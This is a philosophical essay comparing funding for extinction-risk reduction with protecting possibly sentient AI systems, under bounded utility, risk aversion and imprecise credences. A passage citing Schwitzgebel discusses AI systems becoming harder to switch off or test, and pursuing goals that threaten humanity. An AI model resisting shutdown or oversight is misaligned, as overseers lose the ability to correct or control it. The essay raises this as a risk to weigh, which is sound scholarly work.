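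We could avoid the problem by applying the ceiling only to what each project secures, as in the first row, but then the result would depend on how we divide up the work. If the AI systems can feel, ten donors who each spare 10^11 of them would count for about 10^12 in total, while one donor who spared all 10^12 would count for only 7.6 × 10^11.

### Lost happiness and added suffering

The extinction project protects happy lives, while the sentience project prevents suffering, so upper and lower limits on value affect them differently. Each limit also has odd results.

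Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the upper limit with a coin toss. One option gives you 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years. Both outcomes have a probability of one half, so this extreme caution doesn't come from ignoring remote possibilities.

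They also construct a chain of improvements. A plan has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change gives it a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1 percent chance of saving 999. The next raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. Each change multiplies the likelier benefit by ten and at worst saves one fewer life, but after 1,000 changes the outcome with a 0.1 percent chance saves nobody. With a ceiling of 10^12, a chain that began with 10^13 lives would have to include a change for the worse, because losing the 0.1 percent chance of saving lives would outweigh any number of extra lives saved in the likelier outcome.

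A lower limit on value makes people seek risk instead of avoiding it. Suppose an AI company can build its systems in two ways, one of which will certainly cause 10^12 units of suffering. The other has an even chance of causing 10^15 units or none, so its expected suffering is 500 times as great. With a lower limit of −10^12, the certain suffering counts as −7.6 × 10^11 and the gamble as −5 × 10^11, so the company should gamble. Kosonen gives a similar case in which a chance of giving lollipops to two people instead of one makes up for an equal chance of adding a vast number of unhappy lives. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on the badness of suffering even less plausible than limits on the goodness of happiness.

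Capping happiness but not suffering would leave the 100,000 sentience projects at their full value of 10^15, while the 100,000 extinction projects would still be worth only 10^11. But a mugger could get around this cap by threatening suffering instead of promising happiness. The cap could also make saving humanity look harmful, because a long future might be miserable. If 10^16 happy lives count as 10^12 but 10^16 units of net suffering count in full, this happens once the probability of a future that bad exceeds about 1 in 10,000.

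Kosonen's most general objection is that bounded utility can recommend an option that is worse for someone and better for nobody. Suppose Alice's welfare is the only value in the world, and she can have either a welfare of 100 for certain or a coin toss between 210 and 10. If expected welfare measures what is good for her, the coin toss is better because it averages 110. But if we apply the function from Baker's example to the total welfare in the world, the certain option has a utility of 76 and the coin toss 54. Kosonen shows that the conflict remains even if the measure of what is good for Alice is itself risk-averse. This should especially trouble people who accept the total view because they want to do what is best for each person.

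The alternative also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical view must reject at least one of two principles that seem obvious. The first is that an option is better than its rival if it is better than every possible result of that rival. The second is that an option is at least as good as its rival if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The theories with limits that they consider can keep both. This is a good reason to take limits seriously in decision theory, but it doesn't help us choose where to put them, and in the running example, where the ceiling sits determines how much the extinction project loses.

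### Can a cap handle moral doubt?

MacAskill and colleagues hope that the best solution to fanaticism under factual doubt will also work under moral doubt. Baker argues that bounded utility does not carry over so easily. A person may use a moral theory that caps value and still have some credence in one that doesn't, such as the total view, on which every additional happy life adds the same amount of value. If they weigh the theories by expected value, the uncapped theory can still dominate.

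He considers a defence with two premises and a conclusion.

1. Every moral theory that deserves some credence has a ceiling if and only if every rational person's utility has one.
2. Every rational person's utility has a ceiling.
3. So every moral theory that deserves some credence has a ceiling.

The first premise would be true if a moral theory's measure of value were also a claim about what utility function a person should adopt. Baker is unsure whether it is, but assumes so for the sake of argument. There is good reason to doubt this, because a theory can rank outcomes without settling how much risk to take in pursuing them. Someone could consistently think that every life adds equal value and that we should be cautious when we gamble with lives.

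The continuity axiom supports the second premise. Baker replies that it seems rational to value each happy day as much as the last and to be neutral about risk, and a person who does both puts no ceiling on value. Defenders of the premise can answer that such a person will have trouble with the St Petersburg paradox. That is a real objection, but it does not make the premise certain, and Baker needs only a small doubt about it. He also argues that anyone who cannot rule out the total view, and who accepts the first premise, is not entitled to assert the second. This argument is less convincing, since a strong case for the second premise would be a reason to lower one's credence in the total view, though lowering it to zero would still be hard to justify.

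Baker's argument requires both some credence in an uncapped theory and stakes on that theory large enough to outweigh the small credence. The stakes of existential risk can be that large. Suppose a donor is almost sure that value has a ceiling of 10^12 but has a one-in-a-billion credence in the uncapped total view. If the future could hold 10^45 lives, the extinction project's one-in-a-million chance of saving them adds 10^30 to the calculation, far more than the capped theory could add. With only 10^16 lives at stake, it adds 10, and the ceiling still limits the project's expected value. Since the figure of 10^45 assumes digital minds, the result would depend on both a doubtful theory of value and a doubtful theory of consciousness.

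The calculation also assumes that we can compare amounts of value across moral theories. Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without that assumption. Suppose that a person and all the theories they take seriously rank simple gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that when every theory ranks one option at least as high as another, the person does too, and prefers it if at least one theory ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with positive weights, so it has no limit if any theory's utility has none.

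A ceiling on the person's decisions can get around this. We take the moral theories' uncapped numbers and cap them before calculating, as in Baker's example with options A and B, rather than looking for a ceiling inside each theory. This means rejecting the rule that the person must agree whenever all the theories do, since the theories might all favour a gamble that the person finds too risky. Baker considers this proposal plausible and notes that it works even against theories with infinite stakes, but objects that it can hide large differences.

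| | Theory 1 (credence 0.49) | Theory 2 (credence 0.51) | Expected value without a cap | Expected value with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option C | 100,000 | 0 | 49,000 | 49 |
| Option D | 0 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 51 |

Option C seems clearly better, because the two theories are almost equally credible and ten times as much is at stake on theory 1. With a ceiling of 100, both large numbers count as 100 and option D ranks higher. A higher ceiling would fix this case, but the same problem would return with larger numbers. He adds that a person might doubt whether to use a ceiling at all.

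A ceiling can also reverse the ranking of our two causes. Suppose one combined effort has a 10 percent chance of saving 10^16 lives, and another has an 11 percent chance of preventing 10^14 units of suffering. The effort to save lives has about 90 times the expected value, but with a ceiling of 10^12, the effort to prevent suffering has the higher expected value. If we swapped the stakes and probabilities, the ceiling would favour preventing extinction.

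### Giving every moral theory equal influence

Statistical normalisation starts from the principle that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on a decision. In variance voting, the version MacAskill and colleagues defend, we rescale the values each theory assigns so that they have a variance of 1, then calculate expected value as usual. This compresses the values of a theory on which the stakes are enormous, so that theory cannot dominate the decision when our credence in it is tiny.

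Baker thinks normalisation gives up too much, because it removes fanaticism by removing any sensitivity to the stakes. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in need and in Dudeism, a jokey religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Much more is at stake if Singer is right, so Baker thinks this person should spend far more time and money on helping others than on bowling. After normalisation, however, the two views have equal influence.

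Variance normalisation has another problem, which Gustafsson raises in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. Over a series of choices, it can recommend a sequence that is worse than the opposite choices according to every moral theory the person has any credence in. This is a serious defect in a method meant to give each theory its fair share of influence.

Normalisation can affect our two projects differently. Suppose the donor from the earlier example, with a credence of 0.1 in the total view and 0.9 in the view that only people already alive count, can fund the extinction project or a malaria programme that will certainly save 10,000 people. On the total view, the extinction project is worth 10 billion lives and the malaria programme 10,000. On the other view, the extinction project is worth only 8,000 lives, so the malaria programme is better. Without normalisation, the donor should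 fund the extinction project, because its expected value is about a billion lives. With only two options, normalisation makes the gap between them the same size on both views, so the donor should follow the more credible view and fund the malaria programme, even though its advantage on that view is only 2,000 lives.

Both views favour the sentience project over the malaria programme, as long as the AI systems will exist anyway and their suffering matters. The donor's credence of 0.1 that the systems can feel does not weaken this, because it concerns the nature of the systems rather than morality, and each view already includes it in the project's expected value of 10^10.

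For an illusionist about consciousness, the same credence of 0.1 expresses a moral doubt, so normalisation would treat it as a disagreement between two moral theories. The project is worth 10^11 on the first theory and nothing on the second. The second theory has nine times the credence of the first, so the illusionist should fund the malaria programme.

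## Which kinds of risk aversion favour which stake?

Risk aversion can adjust probabilities instead of values, giving some outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Outcome risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst outcomes for the world, and it nearly doubles the value of both projects in the running example. Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to the chance that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. It cuts the value of the sentience project by a factor of ten and the value of the extinction project by a factor of a million.

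### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, imagines a bet on a fair coin that pays you $200 on heads and costs you $100 on tails. The bet's expected value is $50, but you might refuse it even if every dollar is worth the same to you. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows that refusing can be rational. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) explains that a decision depends on how much a person values each outcome, how probable they think it is, and how much they care about the worse possibilities compared with the better ones.

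Her formula builds up an option's value in steps, starting from the worst outcome:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. The outcomes x₁ to xₙ run from worst to best, u(x) is the value of an outcome, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk function r turns each probability into a weight that never falls as the probability rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. Buchak's usual example of a cautious person has r(p) = p², so a 50 percent chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25. The coin bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 to this person, so they refuse it.

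The same person would turn down the risky job in Buchak's example. The job is at a start-up with a 20 percent chance of failing (value 1), a 50 percent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 percent chance of great success (6) and a 1 percent chance of amazing success (7). Its expected value is 4.01, slightly more than the 4 that a dull but stable job offers for certain. When the probabilities of doing at least as well as each outcome are squared, the start-up job is worth 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1, or about 3.10.

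A cautious person still believes the coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but gives less weight to a gain that comes in only half of the possible cases.

### 100 million shrimp or 1,000 people

Clatterbuck applies this theory to a choice between helping 100 million farmed shrimp and helping 1,000 people at a similar cost. If shrimp are sentient, each shrimp's life is worth −0.01 units, and the shrimp project would raise that to 0. The other project would raise the value of each person's life from 10 units to 50. The example uses invented numbers and a 0.1 probability that shrimp are sentient.

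| Option | Total value if shrimp are sentient | Total value if they are not | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | 10,000 | −90,000 | −180,000 |
| Help the shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Help the people | −950,000 | 50,000 | −50,000 | −140,000 |

Compared with doing nothing, helping the shrimp gains 100,000 units in expectation and helping the people gains 40,000. Outcome risk aversion increases the shrimp's lead because it gives more weight to the worst possibility, which is that shrimp are sentient and nobody helps them. Squaring reduces the weight on shrimp not being sentient from 0.9 to 0.81, so the weight on their being sentient rises from 0.1 to 0.19. Helping the shrimp then gains 190,000 units, while helping the people still gains 40,000.

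Many people would object to the shrimp project for a different reason. Clatterbuck describes Jane, a major donor who moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects that she thinks have a 1 percent chance of being sentient. Jane is almost certainly achieving nothing. To represent this concern, Clatterbuck changes what Buchak's formula measures:

DMRAEV = d₁ + m(P₂) × (d₂ − d₁) + … + m(Pₙ) × (dₙ − dₙ₋₁)

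DMRAEV is the difference-making risk-averse expected value. In each possible state of the world, d = x − y, where x is the value if you act and y is the value if you do nothing. The differences d₁ to dₙ are ordered from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of making a difference of at least dᵢ. The function m has the same role as r, and Clatterbuck again squares the probability.

| Option | Expected difference | Difference-making risk-averse value |
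|---|---|---|
| Help the shrimp | 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 | 0.1² × 1,000,000 = 10,000 |
| Help the people | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The order is now reversed. The two projects would be equal if the probability of shrimp sentience were 0.2, since 0.2² × 1,000,000 = 40,000. Under expected value, they would be equal at a probability of 0.04.

Difference-making risk aversion therefore does not always favour humans. Clatterbuck notes that Rethink Priorities' own rough estimate of the probability that shrimp are sentient averages 0.426, which would put the shrimp project ahead again, at about 181,000. She also considers a project that gives a million chickens 2 units each, with a 0.9 probability that chickens are sentient. By her formula it scores 0.9² × 2,000,000, or 1.62 million, far more than either of the others. (Her table gives half that figure, apparently by mistake, but the ranking is the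 same.)

### Applying both formulas to the two projects

Clatterbuck suggests extending this work to digital minds, which could be even more numerous than shrimp and harder to assess. We can do this with the running example by squaring probabilities, as she does, and considering each stake alone.

To apply difference-making risk aversion, we need only the chance that a project makes a difference and the size of that difference. The extinction project scores 0.000001² × 10^16 = 10^4, and the sentience project scores 0.1² × 10^11 = 10^9. To apply outcome risk aversion, we have to compare the world with and without each project, counting extinction as 0 and survival as 10^16.

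- Without the extinction project, humanity has a 0.9 chance of surviving, so the future is worth 0.9² × 10^16 = 8.1 × 10^15.
- With the extinction project, the chance is 0.900001, and 0.900001² × 10^16 is about 8.100018 × 10^15. The gain is 1.8 × 10^10.
- Without the sentience project, the worst outcome is −10^11 and there is a 0.9 chance of avoiding it, so the value is −10^11 + 0.9² × 10^11 = −1.9 × 10^10.
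- With the sentience project, there is no suffering in either case, so the value is 0. The gain is 1.9 × 10^10.

| Rule | Extinction project | Sentience project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| Outcome risk aversion | 1.8 × 10^10 | 1.9 × 10^10 |
| Difference-making risk aversion | 10^4 | 10^9 |

Under outcome risk aversion, the two projects have almost equal value because extinction and AI suffering each have a 10 percent probability in the example. The sentience project's small lead depends on considering the stakes separately. If we put both stakes in one world, with independent probabilities and AI systems that exist whether or not humanity survives, the sentience project's gain is only about 1.74 × 10^10, slightly less than the extinction project's.

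The size of the extinction risk matters more. With squared probabilities, outcome risk aversion multiplies the project's expected value by 2 × (1 − q), where q is the risk of extinction. At a risk of 1 percent, the value nearly doubles, but at 60 percent it falls by a fifth, because survival is then unlikely and a risk-averse person gives less weight to unlikely good outcomes. For the sentience project, the multiplier is 2 − c, where c is the credence that the systems can feel, so its value never falls below the expected value.

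Neither formula gives a project a lower score just because the doubt about it is philosophical. The altered sentience project, where we have a one-in-a-million credence that 10^16 systems can feel, scores 10^4 for making a difference, the same as the extinction project. If 100,000 donors fund copies of each original project and we assess each group's work as a single act, both groups score 10^14.

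Large numbers of animals can produce a similar gap between expected value and difference-making. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* describes a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving one unit of benefit to each of one in 10,000 of the 10^20 krill, horseshoe crabs and other marine arthropods. The expected value is 10^12, more than the 2.3 × 10^11 from certainly helping every farmed shrimp alive. If we square the probability, the value of the first option falls to 10^8, far below the value of helping the farmed shrimp.

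So far, we have assumed that extinction is the worst thing that could happen to humanity. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) discusses the claim that caution on behalf of future people makes preventing extinction less desirable, because survival also carries serious risks. Suppose that if humanity survives, its future will be either as good as 10^16 happy lives or equally bad. Under expected value, preventing extinction is worthwhile if the bad future is less than 50 percent likely given survival. With squared probabilities and a 10 percent risk of extinction, the limit falls to about 45 percent. The change is small, so this degree of caution matters only to someone who is already very pessimistic about the future.

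### What if the machines feel nothing?

The sentience project, as described, does no harm if the AI systems feel nothing, but real efforts to protect AI systems might do harm in that case. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, considers systems that might deserve the same moral consideration as humans but might be no more conscious than a toaster. He thinks either granting or denying them full rights could be catastrophic.

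Suppose we think there is a 15 percent chance that such a system is a person in this sense. Deleting it to save $10 a month would be like rolling a die for $10 a month, knowing that someone nearby will be killed if it lands on 1. If companies created and deleted billions of these systems, and they were persons, it would arguably be the worst thing any society had ever done.

But if we treat the systems as equals and they feel nothing, people could die for the sake of machines. A rescuer who could save either six robots or five humans from a fire would have to save the robots. We would also lose much of our ability to control AI, because switching off a dangerous system would count as killing it, and testing it in a simulated world that it takes to be real would count as deception. In a later essay, *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel adds that existential risk would substantially increase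 if such systems could pursue their aims as freely as people can and developed goals that threaten humanity.

A compromise is to weight each system's interests by our credence that it is a person. With a credence of 15 percent, a rescuer would save five humans over six robots, but would save 100 robots over the five humans. Risk aversion changes how many robots are needed to outweigh the five humans.

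| Rule | Smallest number of robots the rescuer would save instead of five humans |
|---|---|
| Outcome risk aversion | 19 |
| Expected value | 34 |
| Difference-making risk aversion | 223 |

Schwitzgebel rejects the compromise because it makes the robots second-class citizens if they are persons, and if they are not, enough of them will still outweigh human lives. His objection applies to all three rules, since each only changes how many robots that takes. He would prefer that nobody create AI systems whose moral status is unclear, but he doubts that companies and governments would agree to stop.

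Suppose, in the running example, that the sentience project would make AI systems harder to switch off, and so might cause human extinction. The worst outcome is then the loss of 10^16 lives to extinction, perhaps to protect machines that felt nothing, rather than 10^11 systems suffering without help. Under expected value, the project does more harm than good if it raises the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. Outcome risk aversion gives nearly the same limit, because it increases the weight of both dangers by nearly the same factor.

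Difference-making risk aversion gives a much stricter limit of one in 20 million, because a small chance of causing a disaster counts almost double, while the 0.1 chance of sparing the systems counts as only 0.01. The extinction project faces an even stricter limit if it requires safety tests that would hurt sentient AI systems. At a credence of 0.1 that the systems are sentient, the tests could cause up to 10^11 units of suffering and still be acceptable under expected value, but only about 53,000 units under difference-making risk aversion. Someone with this kind of risk aversion might therefore fund neither project, even if each would do far more good than harm in expectation.

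That result depends on what counts as doing nothing. For a donor, it might mean keeping the money. For a company about to build a billion AI systems, it could mean either going ahead as planned or not building them. The harm that the company counts as its own depends on which of these we choose.

### Should we care about making a difference?

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, the wish for the world to be better. They describe Evie, who can give $1,000 either to a health charity or to work on preventing extinction. Her money has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of deciding whether extinction is prevented. People like Evie often choose the health charity and say they are averse to risk, but this explains their choice only if the risk they want to avoid is that their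 own gift will do nothing. Someone who worries about how badly the world might turn out could have more reason to guard against extinction.

Their main argument uses a coin toss like this one, with a number filled in for the larger prize.

| Option | Value of the world on heads | Value of the world on tails | Difference from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | None |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 in either case |
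| B | 10 | 39 | 0 on heads, 39 on tails |

Option A gives equal chances of a world worth 20 and a world worth 10. Option B gives equal chances of 39 and 10, so it is better by stochastic dominance. But A is certain to add 10, while B has a half chance of adding 39 and otherwise adds nothing. If the probabilities of making a difference are squared to reflect risk aversion, A scores 10 and B scores 0.25 × 39 = 9.75. A person who chooses A for this reason accepts a worse range of possible worlds in order to be certain of having helped.

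The same attitude can also be self-defeating when several people have it. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, so if both choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives between them without doing any harm. But each worries about being the one who saves nobody, so both choose the safe project, and together they save the same number of lives but do some harm. Donors to AI welfare could make the same mistake. If exactly one of two theories of consciousness is true, and two donors each help the systems that are sentient according to a different theory, then together they are certain to help somebody. But each may prefer a safer and less valuable project.

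Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with this attitude really want their own lives to be meaningful. They claim only that this is not benevolence, not that it is always wrong. Clatterbuck replies that we can object to Jane's gift to the insects even though our own lives are not involved. She says that if we imagine 1,000 possible futures, we might care how many of them an act improves, as well as how much it improves them on average.

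Her reply shows that the attitude need not be selfish, but it does not answer the coin example. Option A improves the world in both cases and option B in only one, so counting improved futures still favours A, although B offers the better range of worlds. The forum post *Better difference-making views* suggests several repairs, one of which is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with those of doing nothing. A's worst and best outcomes are then each better by 10, while B's are better by 10 and 29, so this repair favours B. It leaves the scores in the running example unchanged, at 10^4 and 10^9. The post warns that some other repairs could favour risky bets even more than expected value does.

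Considered on their own, neither of our two projects stochastically dominates the other. The extinction project gives humanity a slightly better chance of surviving, while the sentience project gives a better chance of a world with both survival and no AI suffering. However, Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that if we are uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of what we choose, stochastic dominance supports many of the choices that expected value recommends. This would leave less room for either kind of risk aversion. Snowden (2015) goes further and argues that risk aversion is unjustified whenever our aims are altruistic.

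The coin example is a strong reason not to use Clatterbuck's formula unchanged, and she says that its formal properties still need work. It is a weaker reason to ignore the worry behind the formula, because sorting the outcomes removes the conflict and still favours the sentience project by a factor of 100,000.

### Are events and theories different risks?

A person might be risk averse about events but not about which theory of consciousness is true, or the reverse. Ana knows how the AI systems work and doubts only whether such systems can feel. For someone like her, which project scores higher for making a difference depends on which of these two kinds of risk aversion she has.

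| Which probabilities we square | Extinction project | Sentience project |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 10^4 | 10^9 |
| Only those of events | 10^4 | 10^10 |
| Only those of theories | 10^10 | 10^9 |
| Neither kind | 10^10 | 10^10 |

The extinction project ranks higher only if we are cautious about theories but not about events. One argument for this depends on what counts as making a difference, which Clatterbuck leaves open. If lowering the objective chance of extinction counts, even when humanity would have survived anyway, then the extinction project is certain to make a difference, worth 10^10 lives in expectation. Only the sentience project might then make no difference, because if machines of a certain design cannot feel, it never had any chance of helping them.

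This argument is unlikely to comfort anyone who worries about futility. In 999,999 cases out of a million, the extinction project would make no difference to people's lives. The argument also assumes that the one-in-a-million figure is an objective chance, with no doubt about whether the safety method can work at all.

The earlier example of betting on a digit of π suggests that we should treat empirical and philosophical uncertainty alike. If you refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip that could win you $200, you have no reason to be bolder when the same stakes depend on whether an unknown digit of π is even, because you still don't know whether you will lose $100. Distrust of poorly grounded probabilities is a separate attitude, which we can also have towards the probabilities of empirical events.

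Moral theories are harder to fit into either formula, because we first have to rank outcomes from worst to best on a single scale, and the theories may disagree about the ranking. If the theories share a scale, caution about them can greatly reduce a project's score. For the earlier donor, a credence of 0.1 in the total view cuts the extinction project's expected value by a factor of ten, but cuts its difference-making score by a factor of 100, from 10^4 to about 100. On Harman's view, the donor's credence doesn't matter. The score is 10^4 if the total view is true and less than 0.01 if only people already alive count.

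## Should poorly grounded probabilities count for less?

The chance of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten is 0.1, and so is the credence that the AI systems in the running example can feel. Both numbers have the same effect on an expected value, but most people would trust the one about the bag far more. Ambiguity aversion lets that difference in trust affect a decision, whatever the probability. It is the strongest case for treating the stakes of extinction and AI sentience differently, because forecasters can at least roughly test their judgement about extinction on related events, while nobody has ever confirmed whether a machine felt anything.

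### What makes a probability well grounded?

The philosopher James M. Joyce distinguishes three properties of evidence, which Clatterbuck summarises in her essay for Rethink Priorities.

- Balance is how strongly the evidence favours a claim over its rivals. It usually shows in the credence itself.
- Weight is the amount of evidence. The more there is, the less a new finding tends to change the credence.
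- Specificity is how finely the evidence discriminates between the claim and its rivals. Unspecific evidence is compatible with a wide range of credences.

*Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr, 2019) uses an example to show why weight matters. One coin is certainly fair, and another comes from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems reasonable for both. But if each coin lands heads three times in a row, the credence stays at 0.5 for the fair coin and rises to 0.8 for the other, assuming every bias was considered equally likely at the start.

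Clatterbuck illustrates specificity with a ruler marked only in whole centimetres. The ruler can show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether the width is 10.4 or 10.6.

The 0.1 credence in AI sentience is poorly grounded in both ways. One good argument about consciousness could change it greatly, and the evidence does not clearly favour 0.1 over 0.05 or 0.2. The 10 percent risk of extinction is somewhat better grounded. However, the extinction project depends on a reduction of one in a million, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish this from a reduction of one in two million. Empirical probabilities can therefore be poorly grounded too.

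Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown probabilities, is common. In a problem from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single set of credences can explain both preferences. Preferring the known urn when red wins implies a credence below 0.5 in drawing red from the unknown urn, and preferring it when black wins implies the same for black, but the two credences must add up to 1.

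Giving less weight to poorly grounded probabilities may be harmless when people bet their own money. It is harder to defend when others could be harmed, since if AI systems can suffer, our poor evidence about them does not reduce their suffering.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Many philosophers think that poor evidence calls for an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Carr discusses Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, so perhaps our credence should be a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8.

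Similarly, suppose that in the running example the extinction project lowers the risk by between zero and two in a million, and the credence that the AI systems can feel is between 0.01 and 0.19. The malaria programme from earlier will certainly save 10,000 people.

| | Lowest expected value | Midpoint | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction project | 0 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^10 |
| Sentience project | 10^9 | 10^10 | 1.9 × 10^10 |
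| Malaria programme | 10^4 | 10^4 | 10^4 |

There are several rules for choosing between such options.

- **Maximin** selects the option with the highest minimum expected value, which is the sentience project.
- **E-admissibility** permits any option that has the highest expected value on at least one probability assignment in the set. If any value in one range can go with any value in the other, it permits either project but not the malaria programme.
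- **Maximality** rules out an option only if some rival has a higher expected value on every assignment in the set. Here it gives the same answer as E-admissibility, though it can be more permissive in other cases.
- **Averaging** replaces each range with its midpoint, or a weighted average, and then maximises expected value. The two projects tie.

E-admissibility and maximality permit a donor to choose either project, and would still do so if the sentience project helped a thousand more AI systems. The projects are therefore not equally good, because if they were, that improvement would make the sentience project the better choice.

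Each rule has drawbacks. Carr reports Elga's objection that E-admissibility lets people pass up a sure gain over a series of bets. She also notes that maximin sometimes requires people to turn down free information. Maximin also depends heavily on the bottom of the range. If we include the possibility that no computer can feel, the sentience project's minimum falls to zero, and maximin selects the malaria programme.

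The answer changes again if we apply maximin to the state of the world instead of the difference a project makes. The expected suffering could be as high as 1.9 × 10^10 units without the sentience project and is certainly zero with it, so the project improves the worst case by that amount. The extinction project does not improve the worst case, because it might do nothing. Someone who dislikes ambiguity about how much suffering exists therefore has more reason to help the AI systems.

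A very wide range of credences can also make it impossible to learn. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses this problem, which philosophers call inertia. Suppose we admit every credence in AI sentience between 0 and 1, and then get a test result that is 1,000 times as likely if the systems are sentient. A starting credence of 0.1 rises to about 0.99, but a starting credence of one in a billion rises only to about one in a million. Because there is always a lower starting credence, the updated credences still span the whole range between 0 and 1.

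### Is one number enough?

Joyce thinks a single credence implies knowledge we do not have. If we treat every bias of the factory's coin as equally likely, the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is 17/101, slightly more than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die. He doubts we know enough about the coin to say that betting on the die instead would be a mistake.

Carr replies that we can have a precise credence, such as 17/101, without being certain that the evidence supports exactly that number. Similarly, we can have a credence of 0.5 in heads without believing that the coin is fair.

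Carr's main objection is that ranges are arbitrary too. If the evidence about the toothpaste is too vague to support 0.44 over 0.45, it is also too vague to support a range of 0.2 to 0.8 over one of 0.2 to 0.80001. A defender of ranges could avoid the sharp boundary by giving some probabilities in the set more weight than others. But Carr thinks these weights express how confident we are that the evidence supports each probability. If so, the defender is using ordinary credences again, some of them about what it is rational to believe.

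She also denies that unclear evidence requires an unclear state of mind. Suppose you promise someone £100 if they wear neon yellow trousers, and they arrive in a borderline shade. It may be indeterminate whether you owe them the money, but you have no duty to pay them in an indeterminate way.

On what Carr calls the most conservative view, we should act on our credence in a claim, not on our credence that this credence is rational. Someone who settles on a credence of 0.1 should then value the sentience project at 10^10, however poor the evidence. Carr deliberately does not say which credence to settle on, so a donor who settles on 0.01 would value it at 10^9. Her argument is a good reply to the view that we must use ranges of probabilities, but it gives little help to donors who cannot find a number they believe.

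### When the evidence cannot tell a credence from zero

Clatterbuck uses specificity to defend ignoring some small probabilities. She relies on Chappell's distinction between chances within a model of the world and doubts about the model itself. At a well-regulated casino with a 38-pocket roulette wheel, the chance of red is 18/38, or about 0.47. At an unfamiliar casino, you might think there is a 50% chance that the wheel is fair and a 50% chance that it always lands on black. Your credence in red is then about 0.24, but that number mostly reflects your ignorance about the wheel.

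She compares evidence to a microscope, which cannot separate objects that are too close together. Weather forecasters may be able to tell a 0.1 chance of rain from a 0.3 chance, but perhaps not 0.11 from 0.12. If our evidence cannot separate two probabilities, we may treat them alike when making decisions. We may therefore treat 0.50001 as 0.5 and 0.00001 as zero.

Pascal's mugging shows why it might matter whether a probability is well grounded. In Monton's version, deciding whether to save your wallet for a second mugger requires comparing two tiny probabilities. Nobody has evidence precise enough to compare them, so Monton recommends ignoring both.

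This defence makes the threshold less arbitrary, because the quality of the evidence helps set it. It also doesn't require us to ignore a missile with a known one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting an asteroid. The case is harder if we know only that the missile's chance of success lies between zero and 1 in 900 million. Clatterbuck admits that rounding that chance down to zero seems reckless. Her best answer follows the philosopher Sarah Moss, who thinks we may act on any credence within our range and choose among them for practical reasons. Since losing the Earth would be much worse than wasting a missile, we should act on one of the higher credences.

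Rounding down is more reasonable when every option carries serious dangers. If terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth, acting on a high estimate of success could be as reckless as ignoring the estimate.

Clatterbuck notes that if our range of credences always includes zero, and we may act on any of them, then we may always round down to zero, and that this problem is especially serious for sentience. Many theories imply that a given machine certainly cannot feel, while others imply that it certainly can. If we could choose whichever theory we liked, we could treat a 0.1 credence as either 0 or 1.

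It is better to ask whether our evidence lets us distinguish our overall credence from zero. For rocks, it probably doesn't. We have no evidence that could separate a credence of 1 in 10^12 that rocks suffer from one of 1 in 10^20, and trying to help them might just as easily hurt them. A 0.1 credence in AI sentience is also poorly grounded, and we may not be able to distinguish it from 0.05. But we can distinguish it from zero, because several serious theories allow computers to be conscious, and we would need strong evidence to give all of them almost no credence.

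For existential risk, the answer depends on how the project works. Suppose an asteroid-detecting telescope and an AI safety grant both appear to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth and how a warning could help. The estimate for the grant may combine several guesses, and the research might also speed up a dangerous technology. Clatterbuck's defence gives us a reason to ignore the grant's effect but not the telescope's.

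### Leaving out what we know to be false

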